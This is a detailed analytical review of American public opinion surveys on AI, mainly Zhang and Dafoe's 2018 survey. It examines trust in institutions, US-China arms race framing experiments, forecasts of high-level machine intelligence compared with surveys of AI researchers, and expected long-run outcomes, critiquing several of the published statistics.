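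The link between monitoring and multinational partnerships is clearer. Each extra point in the importance rating for monitoring multiplied the odds of choosing such a partnership over "none" by about 1.23 (e^0.208), so a respondent who rated monitoring at 10 had nearly three times the odds of an otherwise similar respondent who rated it at 5. The same five-point difference raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 75% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by almost 40%.

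Respondents who rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 10 had roughly twice the odds of choosing the US government as those who rated it at 5, and about 70% higher odds of choosing private firms. Concern had no detectable effect on the odds of choosing multinational partnerships. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on the same survey, reports that 72% rated their concern at 6 or higher, and that the same share rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher.

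Multinational partnerships were popular, even though only 29% of respondents in the 2018 survey had confidence in the UN to manage AI. This may be because the UN is a specific body with a political reputation, while people can imagine a "multinational partnership" as they like. CERN-like organizations and the Partnership on AI, which also bring many members together, were near the top of the 2018 list. A public-private partnership also has an advantage in a forced choice, because it can attract both people who lean toward government and those who lean toward companies.

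Respondents can also choose the option they trust most without trusting it much. The RAND study measured relative preference, while the 2018 survey measured level of confidence, so the percentages from one can't confirm or refute those from the other. The RAND wording also combined managing AI with operating it, which a regulator and a company would normally divide between them.

### Government, companies or independent experts

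In 2018, Americans clearly trusted tech companies more than the federal government to manage AI. A 2026 Verasight poll found the opposite for one company and one task. Anthropic, an AI developer, was in a dispute with the US government over the safety of a new model. On June 18 and 19, Verasight asked 1,690 adults to choose whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe" (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that they trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic.

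This may reflect a change since 2018, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. A company that judges its own model has an obvious conflict of interest, so people may want an outside check even if they don't think well of the government. "Tech companies" in general also scored higher than named companies in 2018. Repeating the 2018 question with the same list would show whether the order has reversed.

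Americans remain divided over trusting the government itself. In 2025, 44% trusted the U.S. a lot or some to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or no trust in it, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The 44% is well above the 27% who had confidence in the federal government in 2018, but "some" trust is a weaker standard than "a fair amount of confidence", and "the U.S." is vaguer than "the federal government".

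AP-NORC's September 2026 poll was about politicians rather than institutions. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few people thought either party had an advantage on it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) summarizes the poll as showing little confidence in either party to manage AI. The result doesn't show that, because someone who trusts both parties equally would also see no advantage.

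Recent surveys show more trust in independent experts. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that trust in government and industry to regulate AI had stayed flat, while people in both parties trusted independent experts to create guardrails. Fathom campaigns for new forms of AI governance that bring different groups together, so the finding favors its agenda. But other pollsters have found support for similar arrangements. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and in 2025 Gallup found majorities in favor of testing by independent experts and government regulation.

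These results fit the 2018 scores for universities and scientific organizations, but people can approve of independent testing without trusting a particular tester. In 2018, 38% expressed confidence in AAAI's category, and 21% had no opinion of it. Support for an "independent" body may fall once it has a name, a budget and a record, as confidence in "tech companies" fell when respondents saw a company's name.

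Support also falls when people have to give something up. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 87% of respondents considered accountability important, but when they had to choose, 53% preferred shared decisions about AI and 35% preferred leaving decisions to companies. Respondents favored international coordination on human-level AI over the United States keeping full control of its own path by a smaller margin, 49% to 41%.

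## Views on an AI arms race and cooperation with China

The US military was among the institutions Americans trusted most to develop AI. About half of respondents agreed that the country should spend more on military AI to keep up with China, and about half agreed that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Short persuasive texts hardly changed these answers. Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents how good each country's AI research was.

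### Four versions of a news item

All respondents read a short news item in which "leading analysts" believed that an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. A randomly chosen quarter of the sample read nothing more and served as the control group. The others each read one of three additional texts.

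According to the nationalism text, some military and tech leaders wanted the US government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The text included a quotation from a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs.

The war-risk text described both countries racing to deploy military AI that they didn't fully understand or control, which could lead to accidents such as a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with a warning from Elon Musk that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of World War Three".

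The common humanity text had the same description of the danger but ended with the views of the physicist Stephen Hawking. He had warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but had also said that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world" if they managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

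| Additional text | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

About a third of respondents were neutral or didn't know.

### Agreement with both policies

Respondents' support for more military AI was almost uncorrelated with their support for cooperating with China (a correlation of −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people didn't see the policies as mutually exclusive. These views are consistent, since a government can build weapons while negotiating limits on them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

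However, asking respondents whether they agreed with each policy may have hidden some disagreement between supporters of the two. People who agree with almost any statement would have agreed with both, raising the correlation between the two answers. Asking respondents to choose between the policies, or to divide a fixed budget between them, would have shown more clearly which one they preferred.

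The 2019 report also says that 29% of those who favored cooperation favored more military investment, which doesn't fit its other figures. Because 48% of the whole sample favored investment and the correlation between the two views was near zero, the share among supporters of cooperation should be close to 48%. The 29% may cover only one of the two "agree" options, for example people who somewhat agreed with both statements.

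### What the war-risk text changed

Zhang and Dafoe found that only the war-risk text had a detectable effect, and only on investment. They write that it reduced agreement with the investment statement "by 27%". But agreement fell from 49% to 46%, a drop of three percentage points, or about 6% in relative terms, so the 27% figure matches neither measure.

The report doesn't state the unit, but the published answers reproduce the figure if it refers to the average score. Answers ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and mean recoding replaced each "don't know" with the overall average of 0.55. That gives an average of 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 in the war-risk group:

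(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 = 0.27

The code in the Harvard Dataverse could confirm this reading. If it is right, the percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. With the same answers numbered from 1 to 5, the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. A clearer description is that the text lowered support by about a sixth of a step on a five-point scale. Strong agreement fell from 23% to 18%, and disagreement rose by six percentage points.

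Even this small effect is uncertain. Its p-value, estimated from the published answers, is about 0.02, which is significant for a single test. But the experiment involved six tests, comparing three texts with the control group on two statements, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.008. Zhang and Dafoe used that correction elsewhere in the survey but don't report using it here.

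The common humanity text is another reason for doubt. It contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and nuclear escalation, yet agreement with investment in that group was 50%, about the same as in the control group. If the description of the danger had changed people's minds, it should have done so in both groups, so the difference must come from the quotations or from chance. Musk blamed competition between nations, which argues directly against joining a race, while Hawking spoke of AI in general and ended hopefully. People may also have reacted to Musk and Hawking themselves, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message.

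The chapter on these results, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, nevertheless concludes from them that communicating the dangers of an arms race "requires explaining policy trade-offs". The authors reason that people who read about war became less keen on investment but no keener on cooperation, and that they might respond better to an explanation of how military investment makes cooperation less likely. None of the three texts explained this, so the experiment didn't test the advice. The authors suggest trying longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos.

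Zhang and Dafoe also write that people who read the war-risk text were more likely to see the two policies as mutually exclusive. The correlation in that group was −0.12, compared with −0.06 in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

### An arms race in every version

Even the control group read that an arms race was beginning, so the survey did not measure what Americans thought without being told this. The 49% who favored more military investment had also just been told that China was spending billions on the same technology, which probably raised support. In a Brookings poll from the same year, Americans were more favorable to AI for warfare if adversaries were developing it.

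The opening may have raised support for cooperation too, since people are more likely to want to avoid a danger they have just read about, so it is unclear whether the opening shifted opinion toward either policy. It may also explain why the nationalism text had no detectable effect, because readers who already knew from the opening that China was investing heavily learned little more from that text.

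Some of the control group had probably already read the war-risk argument. Earlier in the questionnaire, 766 respondents had rated a US-China arms race as one of the 13 AI problems. The description they saw had the same opening about an arms race and nearly the same sentences about loss of control and nuclear escalation, so only the quotation was new to those later assigned the war-risk text. Random assignment would have spread these 766 people evenly across the four groups, so they don't bias the comparison, but they make any effect of the war-risk text harder to detect. Researchers could use the public data to repeat the analysis with only the 1,234 people who hadn't seen the earlier description.

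Without a fifth group that saw no news item, the survey could not measure the effect of the opening. This matters because the term "arms race" was disputed. The 2019 report cites the article "Beyond the AI Arms Race" and warns that exaggerating China's capabilities could worsen tensions between the United States and China.

### Whose AI research was better

Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate the United States in AI research and development "compared with other industrialized countries", and the other half to rate China.

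| Rating | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the world | 10% | 7% |
| Above average | 36% | 45% |
| Average | 26% | 17% |
| Below average | 5% | 4% |
| Don't know | 23% | 27% |

Fifty-three percent rated China above average or best, and 46% rated the United States that highly. The seven-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about four points. Slightly more people called the United States the best in the world, but that difference could be due to chance. China's lead comes entirely from its larger share of "above average" ratings.

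No respondent rated both countries, which limits what can be concluded from the result. A respondent who rated China "above average" might have rated the United States "best in the world" if asked. People may also judge their own country more strictly than a country they know mostly from the news.

Zhang and Dafoe title this part of their chapter "Americans underestimate the U.S. and China's AI research and development". They note that 34% of presenters at a major AI conference in 2017 had an American affiliation and 23% a Chinese one, and that the United States had 42% of the world's AI companies and China 23%. By those measures, respondents who rated either country average or below were wrong. But "above average", the most common rating for China, was a fair answer, since only one country can be the best in the world. The data support the title's claim better for the United States, which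 31% of respondents rated average or below, than for China, which 21% rated that low.

### The chances of cooperation

Respondents also estimated how likely it was that the United States and China "can cooperate" on three issues drawn at random from five. The average estimate was highest for making AI safe and aligned with human values, at 48%, and lowest for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy and civil liberties, at 40%. The table groups the answers into those above 60% and those below 40%.

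| Issue | Likely (above 60%) | Unlikely (below 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | 28% | 32% |
| AI cyber attacks | 25% | 37% |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | 23% | 37% |
| Living standards for people who lose jobs to automation | 19% | 44% |
| Surveillance | 18% | 45% |

On every issue, more Americans thought cooperation unlikely than likely, though, as Zhang and Dafoe write, Americans saw "some potential" for it on each. Between 22% and 26% chose the middle range of 40–60%. They may have thought the odds were even or been unsure.

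The survey report calls the low figure for surveillance unsurprising, since the two governments take different positions on human rights. Yet respondents were just as doubtful about cooperation on living standards for displaced workers, where human rights are not the obvious obstacle. They may have thought each country would arrange its own support for the unemployed. Value alignment may have ranked first partly because of its wording, since a government gives up little by agreeing that AI should be "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" and would give up much more by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons.

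The question also mixes the two countries' ability to cooperate with their willingness to do so. A respondent might think that they could cooperate but never would, and the answer doesn't show whether the respondent wants them to.

### Polls on AI competition in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans to compare the two countries directly, which the 2018 survey had not done. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Most respondents therefore didn't name either country as the leader. China's 24-point lead over the United States is much larger than the seven-point gap in 2018, but the questions differ too much to show how far opinion moved.

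By contrast, *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that just over half of Americans in a Public First survey from the same month saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Wording may explain part of the difference, since "dominant" may suggest large companies and global influence, while "more advanced" suggests technical quality. A poll with fewer neutral answer options could also produce a much higher figure for the United States. If everyone in Pew's poll who chose "about equal" or "not sure" had picked the United States instead, the US share would have been 63%.

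Americans disagree about how important it is for the United States to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 43% called it extremely or very important for the country to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. In the RAND survey of 2025, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale. Because a 6 is only a mild endorsement, that result is similar to the 77% in Pew's survey who called leadership at least somewhat important.

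People also rate competition with China below other goals. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, slightly less than half called competing with China extremely or very important for the government, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control and of protecting workers. As with the two statements in 2018, respondents did not have to choose between goals.

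A Politico poll from the same month did ask about the tradeoff between safety and competition. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries to reduce that danger. Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead. The poll is better evidence of how Americans weigh the two goals than the 2018 experiment, in which people could support both policies.

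The words used for a rival also affect how a poll result can be interpreted. In a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll, 52% said AI policy should give priority to keeping powerful models away from "America's enemies", while 27% chose giving developers freedom to innovate (AIPI, 2025). Democrats (50%) and Republicans (56%) differed little on the first goal. The question didn't name China, and few people would choose to help an enemy, so the 52% can't be read as opposition to an agreement with Beijing.

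Fathom's question on human-level AI is closer to the 2018 statement on cooperation. Slightly more respondents chose international coordination than full American control. But coordination among many countries, including allies, may appeal to people who would reject a deal with China alone.

Americans' general attitudes toward China have become warmer. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine that favors military restraint, cites Gallup figures showing that favorable views rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026. It also cites two polls in which more Americans preferred cooperating with China to limiting its power, by 53% to 44% and by 50% to 40%. In a May 2026 survey by American Compass, a conservative think tank critical of free trade with China, 59% said that the close economic relationship of the past 25 years had been good for the United States. This result is more convincing because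 it contradicts the sponsor's position.

None of these three questions was about AI, and people may welcome trade with a country while wanting to stay ahead of it in military technology. Support for cooperation also depends on the terms. Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* concludes that voters want to work with China where interests align, provided the United States gets concrete benefits and protects its core interests. Agreeing with the 2018 statement meant accepting the loss of "some of the U.S.'s advantages," but the statement did not specify which ones, what China would give up in return, or how either side could check that the other was complying.

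## Expectations of high-level machine intelligence

Near the end of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents when machines would outperform people at almost all economically useful work, whether they supported developing such machines, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be. According to the 2019 report, the median estimate was a 54% chance that the technology would exist by 2028, although 54% was not an answer respondents could give. The public expected the technology much sooner than AI researchers had two years earlier.

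### Two definitions

Under the survey's definition, high-level machine intelligence exists once machines can do almost all of today's economically useful tasks "better than the median human (today)". These tasks include asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent would. Respondents were told to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury.

Zhang and Dafoe compared the answers with a 2016 survey of AI researchers that they had helped to run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the forecasts of 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In that survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant something harder to achieve, machines that accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

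The public's definition required "almost all" tasks instead of every task, and it didn't mention cost. It also compared machines with the median adult, whereas the researchers' definition compared them with the people who do each job. The median adult has never drafted a contract, so a machine could do it better than that person and still be worse than any lawyer. Anyone who takes both definitions literally should therefore expect machines to meet the public's first. The travel agent example may have made that seem closer still, because it suggests a machine that talks rather than one that does physical work.

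### Where the 54% comes from

Zhang and Dafoe coded each answer as the midpoint of one of seven ranges: 2.5, 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 or 97.5%. The table groups the weighted answers.

| Chance that the technology will exist | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 27% | 11% | 7% |
| 40–60% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| Above 60% | 39% | 58% | 68% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13% | 14% | 16% |
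| Published median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Median of those who gave an estimate | 50% | 70% | 88% |

The 54% results from mean recoding, which gave people without an estimate the average of everyone else's. For 2028, 87% of the weighted sample gave an estimate, and the average is

(4.46 × 2.5 + 8.19 × 12.5 + 14.84 × 30 + 20.34 × 50 + 21.08 × 70 + 10.69 × 87.5 + 7.40 × 97.5) / 87.00 = 54.1

The first number in each product is the percentage of the sample that chose that range. The median is the middle answer when all answers are sorted from lowest to highest. People who chose 50% or lower make up the first 47.8% of the sample. The 13.0% who didn't know come next, because their assigned value is 54.1%, and they bring the total to 60.8%. The middle respondent is therefore in this group.

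Without the "don't know" answers, the median is 50%, which represents the 40% to 60% range that the questionnaire labeled "equally likely as unlikely". The median belief could therefore lie anywhere in that range. If people's estimates were spread evenly across it, the median would be about 56%. The published 54% is thus a reasonable guess, but the answers are too coarse to support such a precise figure. The medians for 2038 and 2068 don't have this problem, because they stay the same when the "don't know" answers are left out.

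The main finding also holds after excluding respondents who chose the middle range or gave no estimate. Of the rest, 59% put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 above 60%, and 41% put it below 40%. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave only a 10% chance within nine years, though for a more demanding definition.

### How the authors arrived at 2026

According to the 2019 report, Americans collectively saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026. Zhang and Dafoe calculated this date with the method from the survey of researchers.

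They began with one respondent's three answers, which are points on a graph of probability against time. A person who answers 50% for ten years, 70% for 20 and 87.5% for 50 supplies three such points. The authors then fitted a gamma curve, a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises toward 100%. Two numbers determine it, a shape k and a scale θ. The computer looks for the pair that minimizes the squared distances between the curve and the answers:

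(p₁₀ − F(10))² + (p₂₀ − F(20))² + (p₅₀ − F(50))²

Here p₁₀ is the person's answer for ten years and F(10) is the curve's height at ten years. For the person in the example, a curve with k = 0.5 and θ = 40 comes close, giving 52%, 68% and 89%. It passes 50% after about nine years, in 2027.

In the second step, the researchers averaged all respondents' curves at each point in time. In the third, they found when this average curve reached 50%.

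The survey had no questions about any year before 2028, so the 2026 date depends on the shape of the gamma curves in a period for which there are no answers. The average answer for 2028 was 54%, so the average curve should pass 50% a little earlier. A straight line from zero in June 2018 to 54% ten years later would reach 50% in the autumn of 2027. To reach it in 2026, the gamma curves must rise faster than that at the start.

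*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the same curve-fitting method in a later survey of researchers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers exactly and took no account of the third. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors hardly changed the overall result. The method of combining the curves had a much larger effect. Taking their median instead of their mean would move the American public's date to about 2028, because the median answer for that year was 50%. That two-year shift makes little difference to a comparison with researchers whose date was 2061.

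### Comparing the public with researchers

Zhang and Dafoe doubt that the definitions explain the 35-year gap between the public and the researchers. They think the gap is too large, and they write that their 2017 pilot found similar results with the researchers' definition. But the pilot definition they print is different and, like the public survey's, easy to meet. It describes computer systems that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". The pilot's median probabilities were 44% for 2027, 62% for 2037 and 83% for 2067. These results show that a second group of Americans expected the technology soon, but they don't show that the definition made no difference.

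Other surveys provide better evidence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is close to the public's definition, yet the median expert gave a 50% chance only by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Toby Walsh surveyed both AI experts and readers of a news article about AI. Zhang and Dafoe report that the median expert in his study gave a 50% chance by 2061, and the median reader by 2039. This 22-year gap is hard to attribute to definitions because both groups were in the same study. However, people who choose to read about AI and answer a survey on it are not a representative sample of the public.

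The question format probably made the gap look smaller than it was. The public estimated a probability for each of three dates. Half of the researchers did the same, and the other half named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two formats are logically equivalent, but in the 2016 survey people who named years gave dates about 29% closer to the present. Grace and colleagues averaged the answers from both formats. Using only the researchers who answered in the public's format would have put the researchers' date later than 2061.

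Researchers also disagreed with each other more than they did with the public. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those from North American universities gave a 50% chance within 74 years. The American public's forecast was more than 60 years earlier than the North American group's.

The 195 American respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave an average chance of 48% for high-level machine intelligence by 2028, compared with 55% among everyone else. Their average was much closer to that of the other respondents than to that of researchers who publish on machine learning.

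*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which researchers and members of the public estimated when AI systems would have experiences of their own. Both groups gave a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance, so the public doesn't expect every development in AI sooner than researchers do. This doesn't show that the gap on high-level machine intelligence had closed, because machine consciousness is different from economic usefulness.

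### Researchers' later forecasts

The survey of researchers was repeated with the same definition in 2022 and in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey and compares them with the 2016 and 2022 results.

| Survey | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | AI experts | 2040–2050 |
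| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | AI researchers | 2061 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | American public | 2026 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | AI researchers | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | 2047 |

AI researchers' predicted date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. This narrowed the gap with the American public's 2018 prediction from 35 years to 21. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys of researchers.

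The 2047 date depends heavily on how the question was worded. Researchers who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, while those who estimated probabilities for fixed dates gave a 50% chance within 34 years. Some researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116, almost 70 years after the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. Adamczewski combined both versions into one forecast, which gives a 50% chance by 2073, and argues that news coverage of the survey has mostly quoted 2047.

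Answers to the fixed-date version are the most directly comparable with the public's because they don't depend on any curve. According to Adamczewski, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years and a 30% chance within 20. The American public's medians in 2018 were 50% and 70%. Even after ChatGPT, researchers gave much lower probabilities than the public had before it, though they were still judging the harder version of high-level machine intelligence.

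Newer surveys have not yet replaced these figures. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent results, and Grace replied that those of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, still uses the 2023 survey and warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part.

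The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median panelist expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Panelists also estimated that 23% of the panel would later choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is not the same thing, and corrected the wording after readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*.

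### The AI of December 2026

The date the public predicted has arrived, so the prediction can be compared with existing technology. The result depends heavily on the words "median human". At most work done on a computer, current AI systems outperform the median adult of 2018, who couldn't write software, translate a contract or interpret a scan.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This test is much harder than the survey's definition requires, because a typical adult could not complete most of the projects.

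Physical work is the main reason to think that the definition has not been met. Cleaning, nursing, cooking and building are all economically relevant, and the survey didn't exclude them, so machines that can do most office work but not most manual work don't perform "almost all" relevant tasks. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

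High-level machine intelligence, as the survey defined it, has probably not arrived by the end of 2026. That doesn't refute the forecast, because a 50% chance that it arrives by a given date is also a 50% chance that it doesn't. But the public's expectations now look more accurate than the researchers' forecast of 2061, at least for intellectual work. In 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with AI three years later, in November 2026. The same researchers expected that a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, and they may still be right.

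These estimates don't show that respondents had special foresight. As with the questions on global risks and AI problems, people with no particular view may have stayed near the middle of the scale, which could by itself produce an average like 54%. Respondents gave higher estimates for later dates, so they weren't choosing entirely at random. But they saw the three dates together, and almost anyone would give a new technology a higher chance of arriving within 50 years than within ten.

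### Support for developing it

Among respondents, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% were neutral, and 12% were unsure. The lead of four percentage points is only slightly larger than its margin of error. Support was ten percentage points lower than for AI in general, and the average answer was about a quarter of a point lower on the five-point scale. Answers to the two questions were closely related, with a correlation of 0.61.

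The lower support may reflect unease about more powerful machines, but the wording of the questions may also have contributed. The question about AI in general gave mostly helpful examples, while the description of high-level machine intelligence listed no benefits and compared machines with human workers, which may have made respondents think of job losses.

Support again varied with income, gender and computing experience. It was 47% among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 24% among those below $30,000. Among people with computer science or programming experience it was 45%, compared with 23% among those without. In the regression that accounts for other traits, this experience again had the largest coefficient, at 0.36 standard deviations. A college degree, which had predicted support for AI in general, did not predict support for high-level machine intelligence.

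Men were also more supportive than women, by 39% to 25%. Zhang and Dafoe see this as evidence against the claim that concern about advanced AI is mainly a male preoccupation. Some writers have attributed such concern to male psychology, and others to the privilege of not facing present-day harms such as biased algorithms. The result is only indirect evidence against the claim, because a person can oppose a technology for reasons other than its dangers. A breakdown of expected outcomes by gender would be a better test.

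The 2019 report also identifies groups whose support for high-level machine intelligence differed from what their support for AI in general would predict. People aged 73 and over were more supportive than predicted, by 0.22 standard deviations. The report says that college graduates were significantly less supportive than predicted, but the evidence for this is weak because its own table doesn't mark their coefficient of −0.11 as significant.

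### Good or bad for humanity

In the survey's last question about high-level machine intelligence, respondents chose the long-run effect they expected it to have on humanity. Researchers in the 2016 survey had instead divided 100% probability among five similar outcomes. The table shows the share of the public that chose each outcome and the median probability researchers gave it.

| Long-run effect | Public, share choosing it | Researchers, median probability |
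|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% | 20% |
| On balance good | 21% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 22% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 12% | 5% |
| Don't know | 18% | – |

Among the public, 27% expected a good outcome and 34% a bad one, a gap about twice its margin of error. Expectations were strongly correlated with support for development (0.69), but at least 7% of the sample expected a bad outcome without opposing development, since 34% expected one and only 27% were opposed. Some of these people may have thought the technology was coming whether they wanted it or not.

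The full wording of the worst option was "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Respondents who expected permanent mass unemployment or a dictatorship could choose it without believing that humanity would die out. Respondents who saw a one in ten chance of extinction but thought a good outcome more likely could choose "on balance good". The 12% who chose the worst option are therefore not a measure of how many Americans expected extinction or how many thought it possible.

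The most negative option mentioned extinction, while the most positive read only "extremely good", with no example such as an end to disease. Mentioning extinction may have drawn attention to the worst option or made it seem too extreme to choose. The survey could have tested for these effects by showing half the sample that option without the mention of extinction.

The different formats also make it hard to compare the public with researchers. The public's 12% is the share of respondents who chose an extremely bad outcome, while the researchers' 9% in the 2016 survey is the average probability they gave it. If every researcher had given it exactly 9%, none would have chosen it as the single most likely outcome.

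Zhang and Dafoe tried to solve this by putting both groups on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). They give the public an average of −0.17, which the published answers confirm, and the researchers an average of 0.08. The researchers' figure is hard to reconcile with the probabilities in the same report. An average of 27% for extremely good and 9% for extremely bad already contributes

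2 × 0.27 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.36

For the figure to be as low as 0.08, researchers would have had to consider "bad" 28 percentage points more likely than "good" on average, but their medians were 10% for "bad" and 25% for "good". Dividing the remaining probability in proportion to the medians gives about 0.5. Zhang and Dafoe are right that researchers were more hopeful than the public, but they probably understate the difference.

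In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In the American survey, 33% of the people with an opinion expected a good outcome. Almost half of the researchers who considered good outcomes more likely still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among all researchers, the median estimate was 5%, and 38% gave a chance of 10% or more.

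### The implied 80% risk

Early in the survey, respondents had, on average, given AI a 45% chance of having harmful consequences within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe combine this with the 54% for high-level machine intelligence. They argue that if people believed AI could cause a global catastrophe only after reaching that level, they must have seen about an 80% risk of catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence arrived within ten years.

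The calculation uses the rule that a total probability is the sum of its parts. Let r be the risk if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2028 and q the risk if it doesn't:

0.45 = 0.54 × r + 0.46 × q

The paper assumes that q is zero, which gives r = 0.45 / 0.54 = 0.83, or roughly 80%. It would fall to 66% if q were 20%, and to 58% if q were 30%. If people thought AI equally dangerous either way, q and r would both be 45%.

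There is little reason to think respondents set q at zero. The survey described the risk as AI causing "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", intentionally or not, and didn't mention advanced machines. Respondents later rated AI-assisted cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation as likely to affect large numbers of people within ten years. None of these requires a machine that outperforms humans at almost everything.

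The calculation also treats the whole sample as if it were one person. Suppose that half the respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 90% chance and harm from AI a 10% chance, while the other half gave them 18% and 80%. The averages would be 54% and 45%, as in the survey. But the first half would see a conditional risk of only 11%, and the second half would expect harm from less advanced AI. Researchers can use the public data to test the assumption that only high-level machine intelligence could cause the harm, because the 573 people who rated harm from AI also answered the question about high-level machine intelligence. Anyone who considered harm more likely than the technology can't have shared that assumption.

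The calculated risk of catastrophe also depends on whether one uses means or medians. Among people who gave estimates, the two means are 44% and 54%, and dividing the first by the second gives a risk of 81%. The two medians are both 50%, which would give a risk of 100%.

Respondents' answers to the direct question about outcomes are the strongest evidence against the 80% figure. If they had thought a catastrophe that likely, far more than 34% should have expected a bad outcome for humanity, and more than 12% an extremely bad one. The two questions cover different periods, so respondents could have expected a happier future to follow harm to a tenth of the world, but few probably had that sequence in mind.

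Zhang and Dafoe use the figure to support a more modest idea, that Americans may worry about advanced AI in the long run even though they ranked its dangers low for the next ten years. That idea is plausible without the calculation. The survey could have tested it by asking about global risks over 50 years as well as ten.

### Later polls on human survival

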